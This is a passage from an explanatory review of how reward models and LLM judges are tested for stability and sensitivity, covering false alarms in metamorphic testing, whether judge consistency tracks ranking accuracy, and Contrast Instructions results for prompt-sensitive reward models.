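Cho and colleagues used a tool to apply 36 kinds of test to three language models on four tasks: answering questions, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying relationships between people or things. About 18% of more than 560,000 test runs broke the expected relation. To check for invalid tests, the researchers reviewed over 900 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults.

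*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) reports false-positive rates that vary widely around the average, from 0% to 70%, depending on the type of test and the task. If 15% of pairs flipped and 70% of those flips were false alarms, only 4.5% of pairs would have unjustified flips. Because these rates come from general language tasks, they can't be used as a correction factor for reward models, but they show why reward model researchers need to check their own edits.

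The 62% average could be quite different from the share of real faults among all violations. Cho and colleagues checked three violations for each combination of model, task and test type, so a test that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed thousands of times.

Edits that changed too much or too little were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which made the question hard to understand. The task also mattered, since replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review keeps the general meaning but may reasonably raise a sentiment score.

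Repeating the test doesn't remove false alarms caused by bad edits. When Cho and colleagues ran failed tests ten times, 46% of these false alarms recurred every time, compared with 21% of real faults. A model that correctly reacts to a changed meaning will tend to do so on every run.

A false-positive rate is the share of reported failures that are wrong, while SANE's validity rate is the share of all test cases that are sound. In the 200-pair example, 10% of the edits were invalid, but 53% of model C's flips and 18% of model D's were justified and so wrongly reported as failures. A false-positive rate measured on one reward model therefore can't be used to correct another model's flip rate.

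### Whether consistency indicates quality

Consistency could be a useful sign of a reward model's quality if better judges tend to be more consistent, although a model can also be consistently wrong. Such a sign would be especially helpful where correct labels are hard to get. Caspar Oesterheld tested the idea in a preliminary experiment described on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The experiment used a dataset in which language models rate critiques of arguments on philosophical and other conceptual questions. Language models reworded some of the critiques, and Oesterheld approved 398 of the rewrites by hand.

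Each judge rated both versions of a critique 20 to 40 times on a scale from 0 to 1. The inconsistency measure is the squared difference between a judge's average scores for the two versions, divided by the variance of its scores over the whole dataset. Without the division, a judge that gives almost everything the same score would appear consistent.

Averages from a limited number of ratings differ slightly even if the rewording had no effect, and squaring turns these differences into a positive error. Oesterheld corrects for this by subtracting the expected error:

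squared difference = (mean *x* − mean *y*)² − (variance of *x* + variance of *y*) / *n*

Here *x* and *y* are the scores for the two versions, and *n* is the number of ratings of each. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and *n* is 20, the correction is 0.001. A true difference of 0.03 produces 0.0009, so leaving out the correction would more than double the measured effect. The corrected value can be negative for a single critique, but it is right on average.

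Oesterheld compared inconsistency with how often each judge ranked critiques wrongly, giving more weight to some errors than others. The table shows the correlations.

| Judges compared | Number | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different language models, without one outlier | 32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Different language models, with the outlier | 33 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano with different prompts and temperatures | 116 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
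| Haiku 3 with different prompts | 105 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

More consistent judges tended to rank critiques better, but the relationship was weak. A Pearson correlation of 0.38 means inconsistency accounts for about 14% of the variation in ranking errors between models. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. The outlier was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent model, so removing it changed the Pearson correlation much more than the Spearman correlation.

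The GPT-5 Nano comparison is more relevant to a developer who wants to improve a judge, because it keeps the language model fixed. The correlation is statistically significant but accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Measurement error may have made the relationship look weaker than it is, since nearly all the judges' confidence intervals overlapped. The Haiku 3 results were inconclusive, and Oesterheld couldn't collect more data because the model had been retired.

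Oesterheld points out that dividing by overall variance also favors judges that often give scores of 0 and 1. These extreme scores raise the variance, which lowers the measured inconsistency even if they don't make the judge more accurate. For now, the evidence supports using consistency to find problems in a judge, but not to choose the best judge without labels.

### Responding to real changes

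Researchers haven't always used "consistency" to mean stability. Shen and colleagues (ICLR 2024) call a reward model consistent if it responds correctly when the meaning of a prompt changes. Wu and colleagues call this sensitivity and treat it as complementary to robustness. Consistency scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared with each other.

Shen and colleagues built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for and another asks what ROM stands for. They measured two things:

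- Response consistency is how often the model scores "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" when the prompt asks about RAM.
- Instruction consistency is how often it scores "Random Access Memory" higher with the RAM prompt than with the ROM prompt.

Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, averaged 53.6% for response consistency and 49.4% for instruction consistency across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Human accuracy was about 82% on both, although this figure came from three of the paper's authors judging 100 examples. The reward models averaged 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from the same datasets, so the weakness was not visible in their standard accuracy.

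The low response consistency is clear evidence of a problem. The instruction consistency result is harder to interpret because it compares scores under different prompts. Bradley-Terry training can add a different constant to each prompt's scores, and a high constant for the ROM prompt could make the model fail even if it ranks the answers correctly under both prompts. A researcher can avoid this by counting how often the model prefers the RAM answer for the RAM prompt and the ROM answer for the ROM prompt, since the constant cancels out when both answers are scored under the same prompt.

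To see whether better sensitivity improves training, Shen and colleagues trained one language model with a standard reward model and another with a reward model fine-tuned on contrast examples. Human raters compared their answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They preferred the model trained with the more sensitive reward model 42.2% of the time and the other 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. Other results were:

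| Measure | Standard reward model | Contrast-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, first turn (1 to 10) | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns (1 to 10) | 2.39 | 3.18 |

The 11-point preference gap is about 2.9 standard errors if the questions are independent, so chance differences between questions probably don't explain it. But the study compares only one trained language model for each reward model, so the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. The extra training examples may also have improved the reward model in ways other than sensitivity. Usefulness improved, but relevance and factual accuracy barely changed.

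A stability test alone could not have found the problem in Shen and colleagues' reward models. The table below, which covers edits that change only the prompt, shows why. Its last column is the share of pairs of contrasting prompts for which the model prefers the right answer under both prompts.

| Reward model | Flip rate when the meaning stays the same | Correct reversals when the meaning changes |
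|---|---|---|
| Ideal scalar model | 0% | 100% |
| Scalar model that ignores the prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Random choices | 50% | 25% |

Training a scalar model for stability could push it towards ignoring the prompt if the penalty on score changes is too strong. But stability doesn't have to conflict with response consistency. In Shen and colleagues' tests, training on responses with words replaced by synonyms slightly improved response consistency, and this method is close to the paraphrase training that Wu and colleagues used for stability.

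A stability figure should appear beside a sensitivity figure for the same reward model, on prompts of similar difficulty. The edits in the two tests should also be similar in size, because a model that ignores small changes in wording could pass a stability test with light edits and a sensitivity test with completely different questions. Replacing "RAM" with "ROM" is a useful sensitivity test because it changes one letter and reverses the correct answer.
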